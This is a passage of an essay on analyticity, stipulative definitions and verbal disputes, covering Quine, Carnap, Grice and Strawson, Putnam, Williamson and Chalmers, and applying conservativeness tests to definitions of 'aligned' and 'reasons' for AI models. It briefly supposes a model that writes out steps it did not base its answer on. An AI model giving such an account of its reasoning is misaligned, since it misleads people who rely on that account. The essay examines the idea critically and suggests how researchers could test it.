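Quine next considers the suggestion that two expressions are synonymous if we can swap one for the other in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. (He sets aside sentences about the word itself, such as "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters".) But "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to exactly the same animals. If so, then in a language that can only describe which things have which properties, swapping them never makes a true sentence false, even though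 they differ in meaning.

If the language includes the word "necessarily", we can distinguish synonyms from terms that merely apply to the same things. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is not. But this test works only if "necessarily" applies only to analytic truths, so understanding it requires already understanding "analytic". Quine had tried to explain analyticity by synonymy, synonymy by necessity, and necessity by analyticity. He called this "not flatly circular, but something like it".

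Russell uses two invented words to show why such a circle is a problem. A strice is a number that divides a grison with no remainder, and a grison is a number that a strice divides with no remainder. These look like definitions, but nobody could use them to work out whether 6 is a strice. She also explains why Quine did not take necessity for granted. The empiricists he was arguing with wanted to use analyticity to explain necessity, so it would have been circular for them to explain analyticity in terms of necessity.

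Quine argues that Carnap's artificial languages do not explain analyticity either. If the rules of a language list certain sentences as analytic, we learn which sentences have the label but not what it means, and Quine says the label might as well be "K". If the rules instead list certain sentences as true, we need to know what makes them rules about meaning and not just a list of truths. Quine sees no difference except that the list appears under the heading "Semantical Rules". In a later edition he added that asking which truths of a language are its postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points.

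This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to define "analytic" for every possible language, and Carnap never produced such a definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gave precise definitions for nearly all of the particular languages he constructed, and that his work needed nothing more. Similarly, someone who starts a journey in Toledo can say where they started without a general theory of starting points.

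### Testing beliefs together

Quine considered one more way to explain analyticity. Many empiricists held that the meaning of a statement consists in the experiences that would confirm or refute it. An analytic statement would then be one that any possible experience would confirm.

Quine replied that experience tests statements together, not one at a time. Suppose a cook puts a thermometer in a pan of boiling water and it reads 95 degrees Celsius. She could give up her belief that water boils at 100 degrees, but she could also decide that the thermometer is faulty, that she misread it, or that her kitchen is well above sea level. The reading shows only that at least one of her beliefs is wrong.

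He concluded that people can hold on to any statement whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In the extreme case, they can say that they were hallucinating. He also concluded that "no statement is immune to revision", not even a law of logic. His example was the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or not true), which someone had proposed giving up to simplify quantum mechanics. He thought that statements differ only in how readily we would revise them. We would readily change our minds about whether there are brick houses on Elm Street, but would give up a law of logic only if doing so made the rest of our theory much simpler.

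Quine also suggested why people believe in the distinction. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and it would also be false if "killed" had meant "begat". People therefore tend to suppose that the truth of any statement can be divided into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on fact, and that analytic truths are those with no factual part. Quine thought that science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but that nobody can separate their contributions sentence by sentence.

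Russell argues that this does not refute analyticity unless we accept the empiricist theory of meaning, which most philosophers of language now reject. She imagines a student who learns the law of excluded middle in an introductory logic class. Another professor persuades him to give it up, because vague sentences seem to be neither true nor false. Later he accepts it again, after seeing how many other useful principles he might also have to give up. The student compares whole theories, as Quine describes, and can change his mind for good reasons. But the law could still be true in virtue of the meanings of "or" and "not", because the facts about what those words mean may be hard to discover.

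The idea that meaning could make anything true is puzzling. Russell reports Quine's point that "everything is identical with itself" might owe its truth to how we use "identical", but might just as well owe it to an obvious feature of everything. She answers with an analogy from multiplication. The product of 5 and 3 depends on both numbers, but the product of 0 and any other number is 0. In the same way, the meaning of "all bachelors are unmarried" guarantees that the sentence is true whatever the world is like, without affecting who is married.

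### Quine's exception for new abbreviations

Quine allowed an exception to his doubts about synonymy. When someone introduces a new expression purely to abbreviate a longer one, the two are synonymous because the person created the new one for that purpose. Quine called this a "really transparent case of synonymy created by definition" and wished that every case were as easy to understand.

One example is "raimex", Gupta and Mackereth's abbreviation for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can say who defined it that way and when.

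The philosophers Paul Grice and Peter Strawson argued in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that this concession makes Quine's whole position incoherent. They compared him to a man who claims to understand what it means for one thing to fit into another when it was made to fit, but not otherwise. If "raimex" can mean the same as a longer phrase because someone said so, it should at least make sense to ask whether "bachelor" has come to mean the same as "unmarried man" through long use. They thought people can understand an agreement to use two expressions alike only if they already know what it is to use them alike.

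Russell suggests a way to make Quine consistent. Quine may have thought that the synonymy created by an abbreviation was genuine but too short-lived for the empiricists' purposes. They needed mathematics to be permanently safe from refutation by experience, and someone who introduces an abbreviation can later drop it.

In *Carnap and Logical Truth* (1960), which dates from 1954, Quine accepts that scientists sometimes adopt a sentence by convention, deciding that it will be true. But he calls being conventional "a passing trait", which describes the act of adopting the sentence and is no use for classifying it later. Once the sentence is part of a theory, scientists may revise it for the same reasons as any other. Quine had earlier described the opposite change in *Truth by Convention*, where he observed that as a science becomes more rigorous, its practitioners often turn what was once a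 theory about the world into a convention of language.

For example, scientists long defined the Celsius scale by setting the freezing point of water at 0 degrees and its boiling point, at standard atmospheric pressure, at 100 degrees. "Water boils at 100 degrees" was therefore true by convention. In 1954 an international conference redefined the scale using absolute zero and the temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together. After that, the boiling point had to be measured, and careful measurements put it slightly below 100 degrees. The sentence had been true by definition, but scientists still gave it up once they had reason to prefer another definition.

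In 1986, Quine still called stipulation "unproblematic as a source of truth", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy*, though he denied that logic could originate this way. People need logic to work out what follows from a stipulation, so they can't have obtained all of their logic by stipulating it.

### The three-year-old philosopher and the three-year-old adult

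Grice and Strawson also pointed out that philosophers who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about how to apply them, even to sentences they have never discussed before. This agreement would be strange if they were not distinguishing anything. Quine might reply that a mistaken theory misleads them all in the same way, but he would have to show this, and finding fault with some definitions would not show it.

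Grice and Strawson also thought that Quine was demanding too much, because he wanted a strict definition of "analytic" that avoided every closely related word. Nobody can define "morally wrong" without using words like "blameworthy", but few people conclude that the phrase is meaningless.

Grice and Strawson describe two conversations instead of giving a definition. In one, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of mathematical logic. His listener assumes that he is exaggerating, and when he insists that he means it literally, she refuses to believe him. But if the child then appeared, explained the theory correctly and answered questions about it, she would have to admit that he had told the truth.

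In the other conversation, the man says that the three-year-old is an adult. Again the listener looks for some other meaning. Perhaps the child is very sensible, or has stopped growing. The man says no, the child is just an adult. She would then say that she did not understand him, rather than that she disbelieved him, and that he might not know what the words meant. No matter which child he then showed her, she would at most see what he had been trying to say.

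The difference between a claim we can't believe and a claim we can't understand lets us introduce the distinction without using any of the words in Quine's circle, though it doesn't give us a sharp boundary. Quine could reply that these reactions only show how reluctant we are to revise each belief, and that incomprehension is what extreme reluctance feels like. But the listener in the first conversation knows what would change her mind, while the listener in the second doesn't know what she is being asked to look for, and this seems to be more than a difference in reluctance.

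Grice and Strawson also accept that people may someday reject any sentence they now hold true. But they distinguish finding out that one was wrong about the facts from starting to use the words in a different sense. The Celsius example looks like a change of sense, since "100 degrees" meant something slightly different after 1954. If so, the old sentence was analytic, and the claim that turned out to be slightly false is a different one made in the same words.

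This reply depends on being able to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief, and Quine and Carnap may have differed over this. Evie Willems explains that Carnap closely tied a language's identity to its analytic truths, while Quine preferred to describe languages in terms of behaviour. Scientists who give up a rule are therefore speaking a new language on Carnap's account, but on Quine's there may be no good reason to say so.

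### Kinetic energy and cluster concepts

Grice and Strawson accepted that in some scientific cases it might be pointless to ask whether people had changed a concept or a belief. They could not give an example, and suggested that this might be because they did not know enough science. Hilary Putnam gave one in *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962).

Before Einstein, physicists held that the kinetic energy of a body with mass m and speed v was ½mv². It would have been natural to call this the definition of "kinetic energy". According to Einstein's theory of relativity, however, the kinetic energy of a body is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. The two formulas give almost the same result for a train or a bullet, but at four fifths of the speed of light, the old formula gives less than half the correct value.

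Putnam thought that "kinetic energy" did not simply mean ½mv². If it had, Einstein could not have shown that physicists were wrong about kinetic energy, because he would have been talking about a different quantity with the same name. Kinetic energy had a place in many laws. It was the energy a body has because it is moving, it could turn into heat, and it was included in the conservation of energy. Physicists gave up one formula and kept enough of the rest that they could reasonably say they were still talking about the same thing.

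Putnam called such terms "law-cluster concepts". A group of laws fixes what each term refers to, so scientists can give up any one of the laws without changing what the term refers to. Putnam, citing Quine's remark about convention, held that it matters little whether somebody once introduced one of the laws as a definition. Even if physicists had adopted ½mv² by stipulation and arrived at Newton's law of gravity by generalising from observations, both formulas later played the same sort of role, and Einstein challenged both.

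Putnam still thought some statements were analytic, including "all bachelors are unmarried." "Bachelor" is not part of any such cluster, because there are no important laws about bachelors. English speakers identify bachelors by finding out whether they are unmarried men, and without this criterion the word would have almost nothing to fix its meaning. His reason for counting the statement as analytic also makes such truths rather unimportant. The more people learn about a thing, the more ways they have to identify it, and the less any single statement about it works as a definition.

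### Williamson's doubt about understanding

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued against the view that anyone who understands an analytic truth, such as "every vixen is a female fox", must accept it. The view is attractive because it would explain why analytic truths are easy to know.

Williamson imagines a native English speaker called Peter who thinks that "every vixen is a vixen" is true only if there are some vixens. Peter also believes, absurdly, that there are no foxes and hence no vixens, so he refuses to accept the sentence. He is wrong about foxes and probably about logic, but he still understands English. He uses "every" and "vixen" much as everyone else does and has no trouble in conversation. Williamson also cites the logician Vann McGee, who has published counterexamples to the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Many logicians think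 McGee is mistaken, but none of them would say he doesn't know what "if" means.

Williamson infers that understanding a word does not require assent to any particular sentence. People count as understanding a word because they take part in the general practice of using it, and they can make up for an unusual view in one place by speaking normally elsewhere. This counts against Grice and Strawson's listener, who was ready to suspect that the man did not know the meaning of "adult". If he had an elaborate theory of childhood and otherwise used the word normally, she might have to say that she understood him and that he was wrong.

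Williamson still thinks that synonymy is philosophically important, even though he thinks analyticity is not, so he does not doubt meaning in general. His argument also does not rule out the modest notion that Quine later accepted, on which a sentence is analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. This notion concerns how people learn, and a person may later doubt what they learned. Philosophers remain divided over the distinction. Russell reports that in a 2009 survey 65% accepted it or leaned towards accepting it, while 27% rejected it or leaned that way.

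### Chalmers starts from disputes

Chalmers suggests using verbal disputes to describe analytic sentences, whereas most philosophers have tried to explain analyticity first and then use it to explain verbal disputes. He thinks we can often recognise a verbal dispute by how it proceeds. Roughly, a sentence is analytic if any dispute over it would have to be verbal. For example, if someone says that a certain bachelor has a wife, and we agree with them about the man, the wedding and the law, we can only be disagreeing about what "bachelor" means.

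This avoids Quine's circle as long as we can recognise verbal disputes without first deciding which sentences are analytic. That may be hard in some cases, since recognising them seems to rely on judgments about meaning. Chalmers himself presents the reconstruction as speculative. Williamson's Peter raises a further difficulty. His dispute with us over "every vixen is a vixen" is about foxes and logic, so it is not verbal, and it seems to prevent even that sentence from being analytic. The natural response is that a sentence is analytic for certain people, against a background of things they agree on. This notion is weaker than Kant's or Carnap's, but we need nothing stronger to tell two people that they are arguing about a word.

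In *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Chalmers defends something close to Carnap's test with imaginary cases. Quine's objections do not stop people from judging whether a word would apply in a described situation, even when they can't define the word. Enough of these judgments can settle what a word means, and so can settle verbal disputes, but Chalmers thinks they seldom settle anything else. Suppose a philosopher proves that "free will" means the ability to do what one wants. An opponent who had denied that people have free will can accept this, agree that people often have free will in that sense, and keep the view they cared about, which is that this ability does not make people morally responsible for what they do.

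### What a stipulation needs

A stipulative definition needs much less than the empiricists wanted from analyticity. When Ana writes at the start of her article that "intelligent" will mean "able to beat a grandmaster at chess", everyone can see who gave the word this sense, when, and why. This doesn't depend on how "bachelor" came to mean "unmarried man" or on whether arithmetic is analytic.

Ana's definition also doesn't have to be permanent. If she finds that skill at chess doesn't predict anything else she cares about, she can adopt a different definition in her next article. Within each article, she keeps track of which sentences follow from her definition and which are claims about programs. She can draw that distinction for one article even if Quine is right that no sentence belongs permanently on one side of it.

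Ana also doesn't need every reader to accept what follows from her definition. A reader might believe that computers only imitate chess and never play it, and so deny that any program is intelligent even in Ana's sense. This reader understands the definition but disagrees with Ana about what computers do, and they can argue about that.

The arrangement is temporary partly because other people adopt the word. If researchers start to connect Ana's word with how quickly programs learn, how they cope with new games and how they perform outside chess, "intelligent" may come to work as "kinetic energy" did. They will then have several tests for intelligence, which may give conflicting results. Someone who finds a program that beats grandmasters but fails every other test may reasonably say that it is not intelligent, and Ana can't prove them wrong by pointing to the first line of her article.

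## What a stipulative definition can and cannot make true

Ana can decide what "intelligent" will mean in her article, but defining a word won't make any program better at chess. Gupta and Mackereth's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation. If someone swapped the two planets' names, the sentence "Mercury is larger than Venus" would become true, but neither planet would change size.

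People are unlikely to make this mistake about planets, but it is easier to make with a word like "aligned", especially when the definition has more than one part. Logicians have two conditions that help catch it.

### Eliminability and conservativeness

Suppose people already understand a language and someone adds one new word to it by definition. Traditionally, the definition has to meet two conditions, which Gupta and Mackereth state roughly as follows:

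- **Eliminability:** for every sentence that contains the new word, there is a sentence in the old vocabulary that is provably equivalent to it, given the definition.
- **Conservativeness:** if people can prove a sentence in the old vocabulary with the help of the definition, they could already prove it without the definition.

For example, let a "mid" number be any number greater than 3 and less than 10. "Some mid number is a square" then means "Some number greater than 3 and less than 10 is a square." This is true because 4 and 9 are squares, and anyone could have proved it before we defined "mid."

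A definition that meets both conditions can still be very useful. Fox (2010), in *Quine's Master Argument*, gives the example of "group" in mathematics, which abbreviates a long description of a domain of elements that has an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. Fox points out that when someone first introduces the term, it makes no sense to ask whether that is really what a group is. Even Quine accepted this kind of abbreviation. Mathematicians could in principle state every theorem about groups without the word, but the theorems would be very hard to read, and mathematicians might never have thought of some of them.

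A definition can easily break the conditions. Suppose someone defines a "mid" number as any number greater than y and less than 10, without specifying y. Then 5 is a mid number if we take y to be 4, but not if we take y to be 6. The definition therefore implies a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Conservativeness needs careful wording, because every stipulation makes some new statements true. Once Ana has defined "intelligent", for instance, her article contains a definition. Gupta and Mackereth also discuss a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a detective announces that "Jack the Ripper" will name whoever committed a certain series of murders. She can then be sure, without any investigation, that if one man committed them, Jack the Ripper did. Kripke argued that this is not a necessary truth, since the same man might have lived a blameless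 life. So the detective seems to have learned something about the world just by introducing a name. But this doesn't help her identify the murderer, because all she can conclude from it in her old vocabulary is that if one man committed the murders, one man committed them.

### Tonk

People can also introduce a word by giving rules for reasoning with it. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show how badly this can go wrong. It joins two sentences, as "and" and "or" do, and *A Landscape of Logics* (2022) gives its two rules:

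1. From A, infer "A tonk B".
2. From "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule lets us infer "Paris is in France tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "Paris is in France", and the second then lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese. Any sentence could replace "the moon is made of cheese", so we can prove whatever we like. *A Landscape of Logics* concludes that we cannot add certain rules to a logic "on pain of triviality", meaning that adding them would make every sentence provable.

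Either rule would be harmless without the other. "Or" obeys the rule for introducing tonk, since "Paris is in France" implies "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese." "And" obeys the rule for removing it. Maruyama, in *Prior's tonk, notions of logic, and levels of inconsistency*, blames the inconsistency on equivocation, the fallacy of using one word in two senses. The comparison with "or" and "and" suggests that a person introduces "tonk" as if it meant "or" and removes it as if it meant "and".

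The damage also depends on the background logic. *The Meaning of Tonk* considers a logic without "cut", the principle that lets us chain inferences. Without it, we can't always combine the step from A to "A tonk B" with the step from "A tonk B" to B, and tonk can be conservative. But people who argue about AI systems chain inferences all the time, so they would lose a lot by giving up cut to save a definition.

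Fox thinks that Prior's argument is an instance of Quine's more general argument that people can't get all of their logic by stipulation. Suppose someone tries to justify "every statement is true or not true" by appealing to a table that shows when sentences with "or" are true. The table supports this only if we assume that every statement is either true or false. But a person must already understand "either ... or" to use that assumption, and anyone who understands it doesn't need the table.

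### Two clauses for "aligned"

Suppose the developer of an AI model fixes the meaning of "aligned" with two clauses:

- **Test clause:** Any model that passes test battery B is aligned.
- **Harm clause:** No aligned model harms its users.

Both clauses may seem like reasonable meanings for the word. Together, though, they imply that no model that passes B harms its users, because any model that passes B is aligned under the test clause, and no aligned model harms its users under the harm clause.

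The word "aligned" doesn't appear in this conclusion. It is a claim about tests and harm, in words everyone already understood, and nobody could have proved it before the developer defined "aligned". So the two clauses break the conservativeness condition, and the developer has presented an empirical claim as a definition.

The claim may well be false. If B consists of 500 questions in English, a model might answer them all perfectly and then recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to someone who asks in Portuguese.

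As with tonk, neither clause causes trouble alone. Whatever the models were like, we could satisfy the test clause by calling every model aligned, or the harm clause by calling no model aligned. Someone checking each clause separately would therefore find nothing wrong. The fault is particularly hard to spot if the test clause is in a glossary and the harm clause comes forty pages later.

The next table sets out how a person who obeys both clauses has to use the word.

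| Kind of model | May we call it "aligned"? |
|---|---|
| Passes B and harms no users | We must |
| Fails B and harms no users | We may choose |
| Fails B and harms users | We must not |
| Passes B and harms users | We must, and we must not |

If any model passes B and harms users, nobody can obey both clauses. Gupta and Mackereth describe a strict version of conservativeness under which a definition must not rule out any situation that the old language allowed. The two clauses together rule out a model that passes B and harms users, which is what the developer ought to be looking for.

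The clauses also fail the eliminability condition. Two people could agree about every test result and every harm, obey both clauses, and still disagree about whether to call a model aligned if it fails B but harms no users. So no description in the old vocabulary can be equivalent to "aligned". Logicians call this kind of argument Padoa's method, after Alessandro Padoa, who published it in 1900.

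Suppose a model passes B and then harms someone. The developer might say that the model was never aligned, which abandons the test clause. She might say that by "aligned" she meant only that a model passes B, which abandons the harm clause. Or she might deny that the person was harmed, but she would need a reason other than her definition.

### Splitting the word

The developer can repair this by using two words. Let "B-certified" mean "passes test battery B", and let "user-safe" mean "does not harm its users". Both definitions are eliminable and conservative. Her conclusion becomes "Every B-certified model is user-safe", a hypothesis she could test by following certified models after their release and recording how often they harm their users.

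She may find that it is nearly true, with one certified model in fifty causing harm. Customers might reasonably choose certified models because of that finding. But she probably wouldn't look for exceptions if she thought her definition had already ruled them out.

If she would rather keep the single word "aligned", she can't define it so that passing B proves a model is aligned and being aligned guarantees that it is safe. If "aligned" means "passes B", a test can show that a model is aligned, but an aligned model may not be safe. If it means "does not harm its users", every aligned model is safe, but passing B is only evidence that a model is aligned. If it means both together, a model can pass B without being aligned. Researchers' definitions of alignment are more complicated, but anyone can check them in the same way, by replacing the word "aligned" with its definition and seeing what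 follows.

A developer who defines "aligned" as "passes B" must also decide what to do about models that have never taken the test. Mathematicians have a similar problem with division by zero. Gupta and Mackereth say we can either treat expressions like "5/0" as improper or give them an arbitrary value, for instance by stipulating that any number divided by 0 is 0. Such a stipulation keeps the rules simple but has odd consequences. For example, dividing two different numbers by the same number can give the same result, because 5/0 and 3/0 are both 0.

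Likewise, if the developer counts every untested model as unaligned, most unaligned models may turn out never to have harmed anyone. This might be only because hardly anyone has run test B, but it would sound like an important discovery about alignment.

### Can a definition ever prove something new?

Some philosophers of mathematics think the conservativeness condition is too strict. Their main example is Hume's Principle, on which the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if we can pair the Fs one to one with the Gs. For example, a waiter who sees a knife beside every fork can conclude, without counting, that there are as many knives as forks.

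If we add this principle to a sufficiently powerful logic, we can derive all of ordinary arithmetic. Bob Hale and Crispin Wright therefore defend it as a definition of "the number of". According to Gupta and Mackereth, however, the principle breaks both conditions. We can use it to prove that there are at least ten objects, or at least a million, which we might not expect to follow from the meaning of a phrase.

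The logician George Boolos constructed a principle of the same general kind as Hume's Principle. It is consistent by itself, but the two contradict each other. So we can't accept every such principle as a definition, even if each seems harmless on its own. Gupta and Mackereth think that anyone who wants to allow some exceptions to conservativeness must explain how those exceptions differ from stipulating that Mercury is larger than Venus.

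Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation. But even if Hale and Wright are right about numbers, that would give little support to the developer's definition of "aligned". Whether models that pass B harm people depends on what happens to those people, so her claim is much more like the one about Mercury.

### Mill's dragon

People also go wrong by treating a definition as evidence that something fits it. In *A System of Logic*, Mill defines a dragon as a serpent that breathes flame, and then constructs this argument:

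1. A dragon is a thing that breathes flame.
2. A dragon is a serpent.
3. Therefore, some serpents breathe flame.

Mill accepted this form of argument as valid, and both premises merely repeat parts of a correct definition. But the conclusion is false, and a valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Mill inferred that the definition doesn't supply the real premises, which must be that a dragon is a really existing thing that breathes flame and that it is a really existing serpent. Both are false, which explains how a valid argument could reach a false conclusion.

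Most logicians today would agree with Mill that the argument needs the premise that there is at least one dragon, but they would explain the failure differently. They would say that "all dragons are serpents" is true if there are no dragons, so the argument is invalid without that premise.

Mill recommends replacing "is" with "means". The premises then state what the word "dragon" means, and it follows only that some word that means a serpent also means a thing that breathes flame. That conclusion is true, but a definition by itself can support only conclusions about what words mean.

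We can't tell from the wording of a definition whether its author also assumes that the thing exists. Mill observed that "a centaur is an animal that is half man and half horse" has the same form as "a triangle is a figure with three straight sides". Replacing "is" with "means" loses nothing from the definition of a centaur, but it removes from the definition of a triangle the assumption that there can be such a figure, which geometers need.

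Mill made the same point about circles. Suppose a geometer draws a circle centered on A, passing through B and C, and infers that the line BA is as long as the line CA. It makes no difference to the proof whether the figure is called a circle. The geometer could have said "draw a closed line on which every point is the same distance from A", and the lengths would still be equal. But the proof does depend on the assumption that such a line is possible. He thought we could discard every definition in Euclid without making the theorems any less certain, as long as we kept assumptions like this one.

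Names can hide the same assumption. Suppose a company announces, "Halcyon is the version of our model that no user can trick into giving dangerous advice." A salesman later tells a customer that no user can trick Halcyon into giving dangerous advice. This sounds like the result of a test, but he may only be repeating how the company introduced the name. If every version can be tricked, "Halcyon" doesn't name anything. For this reason, as Gupta and Mackereth explain, in classical logic we can define a name by a description only if we first prove that exactly one thing fits the description.

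### Slipping back into the ordinary sense

The most common failure in practice involves a single clear definition that breaks neither condition. An author stipulates a narrow sense for a familiar word and later draws a conclusion that follows only from its ordinary sense. Swartz noticed how quickly authors do this. It is especially easy with a word as flexible as "reasoning".

Mill distinguished two senses of "reasoning". In the narrow sense, to reason is to draw conclusions from general statements, as in "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." In the wide sense, it is to infer any assertion from others one already accepts, which includes generalising from observations. Mill adopted the wide sense, claiming that every author may define his own subject provisionally. He then argued separately that the wide sense also fits ordinary English better. A reader can therefore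 reject his claim about English and still follow his book.

Now consider an invented argument about a language model, a program that generates text:

1. In this article, a language model "reasons" if it writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.
2. Model M writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.
3. Therefore, Model M reasons.
4. Therefore, Model M bases its answers on the steps that it writes out.

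The author is entitled to the definition in line 1, and anyone can check line 2 by looking at the model's output. Line 3 follows from these two lines. Line 4 seems to follow too, because people who reason, in the ordinary sense, accept a conclusion based on something else they accept.

We can use eliminability to find the mistake. If the author has kept to the stipulated sense, the argument should work as well when we replace "reasons" with its definition. Line 3 then becomes "Model M writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer", which only repeats line 2. It doesn't follow that the model bases its answers on those steps. A pupil can copy an answer from the back of the textbook and then invent the working, and a model might do something similar. Researchers could test this by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

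This is the same problem as with "aligned", except that the author has written only one of the two clauses, that a model reasons if it writes out steps. Readers supply the other from ordinary English without noticing, that anything that reasons bases its answers on its steps. Together, the two clauses imply that every model that writes out steps bases its answers on them, which is a factual claim.

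Gupta and Mackereth raise a related question about scientific theories. Even if a theory in physics can define its own terms by stipulation, do those meanings match the ones physicists actually give the terms? If they don't, whatever the stipulation makes certain isn't what physicists had been claiming.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Suppose a critic adopts Mill's narrow sense, on which only drawing conclusions from general statements counts as reasoning. She finds that Model M solves puzzles by generalising from examples, and correctly concludes that it doesn't reason in her sense. If she then says that it can't work out anything it hasn't been told, she has returned to a wider sense of the word. Her own finding contradicts this claim, because generalising from examples is a way of working things out.

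The safest precaution is to invent a new word. Readers would not take "Model M step-writes" to imply anything about how the model arrives at its answers. But few people will want to read an article about an unfamiliar term, and some authors prefer the familiar word because it suggests more than they have shown.

An author who wants to keep the word "reasons" can instead state the missing premise: "Models that write out intermediate steps base their answers on them." Readers can then ask for evidence, and the author may have some. The premise might hold for arithmetic problems but not for questions about ethics.

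Even a careful author can't prevent every misunderstanding. A newspaper may report that researchers have found that Model M reasons, but leave out their definition of "reasons". People who read only the newspaper will take the word in its ordinary sense, though nothing in the researchers' paper was false.

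## How to test whether a dispute is only about words

People who are arguing have usually not defined their terms, and they may not realise that they are using the same word in different senses. The obvious way to find out is to ask each of them for a definition and compare the answers.

### Comparing definitions

Ana and Ben could do this, but Ishmael probably couldn't, and people who do offer definitions may misdescribe their own usage. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, imagines one speaker who believes "bachelor" applies to all men and another who believes it applies to all unmarried people. If someone asks them about particular cases, both may find they wouldn't call a married man or an unmarried woman a bachelor. If so, they meant the same thing all along, despite their conflicting definitions.

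People can also have a verbal dispute when they mean the same thing by a word, as the campers did if they all used "round" in its ordinary English sense. Cohnitz quotes an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth, and Guido, a native German speaker, replies that there are far fewer. Guido knows how many people there are, but he thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German. Since he intends his words to have their usual English meanings, he has denied what Fozzy asserted, and he is wrong. Yet they don't disagree about the size of the population.

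Guido's dispute is verbal on Chalmers's preferred account because a disagreement about what "billion" means fully explains it. A dispute isn't verbal if a disagreement about meaning merely causes it. Two astronomers might fall out so badly over the meaning of "planet" that each starts to oppose whatever the other says about the department's budget. Their budget dispute would still be about money, even though a disagreement about a word led to it.

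Cohnitz doubts that everyone who uses a word has beliefs about its meaning. He cites evidence that children can use words competently before they can think about words as such. Two small children could therefore presumably quarrel over whether a tomato is a fruit without having any beliefs about the word "fruit". He also notes that, on many theories, a community's usage fixes what Guido thinks as well as what he says. Guido would then believe, correctly, that "seven billion people" means seven billion people, and it would be hard to say what he and Fozzy disagree about.

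The problem with Guido seems manageable, because he also believes that a billion has twelve zeros, and Fozzy doesn't. For the children we can use the rougher formula, on which reasonable parties to a verbal dispute would agree on the sentence if they agreed on the word. Cohnitz prefers a similar test, on which a dispute is merely verbal if it would disappear once the parties distinguished the senses in which they use the crucial words. He takes a speaker's sense of a word to be how the speaker would apply it to possible cases after ideal reflection, which recalls Carnap's questions about imaginary birds.

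The formula still needs a restriction. According to Cohnitz, Carrie Jenkins observed that it would cover two actors who quarrel over a word on stage, so she requires the parties to be sincere. Cohnitz adds that they must believe they disagree. Some historians think Carnap and Quine agreed about how to find out what exists, and differed only over whether to call this work "ontology". If both men knew this, only their readers thought they were disputing what exists.

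### The elimination test

Whichever of these accounts is right, it is often hard to find out directly whether two people mean the same thing by a word. Chalmers's elimination test gets round this by taking the word away:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any words that both parties accept as synonyms for it.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original dispute.
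3. If they find one, ask whether they might be using some word in the new sentence differently. If so, ban that word too and repeat.
4. If they find no such sentence, conclude that the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless they have simply run out of words for what they disagree about.

Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute accordingly. Carla and Dev agree on what "intelligent" means but disagree about whether the chess program chooses its own moves. If they agreed that it does, they would agree that it is intelligent, and if they agreed that a hidden grandmaster chooses them, they would agree that it isn't. They may also disagree about tomorrow's weather, but that isn't part of the dispute, because settling it wouldn't help them decide whether the program is intelligent.

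Astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet can agree on its size, its orbit and what else orbits nearby. If we ban the word "planet", it is hard to find any remaining disagreement about Pluto. They might still disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition, and settling that might lead them to agree on whether to call Pluto a planet. But Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement as part of the dispute about Pluto, because settling it would resolve the dispute only by settling how to use the word "planet".

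Philosophers' disputes about free will may or may not be only about words. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. If both sides stop using the term "free will", they may still disagree about whether people would be morally responsible for their actions if determinism were true. In that case, their dispute is about more than the term "free will", though they may need to run the test again on "morally responsible".

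Or they may find that they agree about responsibility too. Both might think that determinism allows people to be responsible to some degree, but not enough to justify punishing them simply because they deserve to suffer. Their dispute was then about whether "free will" requires the higher degree of responsibility. Chalmers suggests that Peter Strawson and his son Galen may have had a real disagreement about responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart, a compatibilist, and Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, may have differed only over the word.

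People who use Chalmers's test have to judge whether the remaining disagreement is verbal, using clear cases to help them with unclear ones. He doesn't offer the test as a definition of a verbal dispute or as a mechanical procedure. People who use it may also find a real disagreement that merely accompanies a wholly verbal dispute. He thinks this does little harm, since it gives them something better to argue about.

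### Replacing a word with numbered terms

In many philosophical disputes, each side has its own answer to a question such as "What is freedom?" or "What is knowledge?" Chalmers recommends what he calls the subscript gambit for these disputes. We ban the disputed word and introduce two numbered terms, one for each answer.

Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We can call the first ability "freedom-1" and the second "freedom-2". The philosophers may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, or about whether freedom-1 is what people really value. If they agree about these and all similar questions, they were probably arguing only about the word "freedom".

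Chalmers also applies the gambit to physicalism, roughly the view that everything depends on the physical. Some physicalists mean that everything depends on the properties described by a completed physics, whatever those turn out to be. Others add that none of those properties can be mental. Once each thesis has its own number, he finds it hard to think of anything left to dispute, except which thesis is more important or which one people in an earlier debate meant.

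Numbered terms such as "freedom-1" are useful because they have no established meaning. People have to look up the definition, and aren't tempted to add whatever else they associate with freedom.

### Ana and Ben take the test

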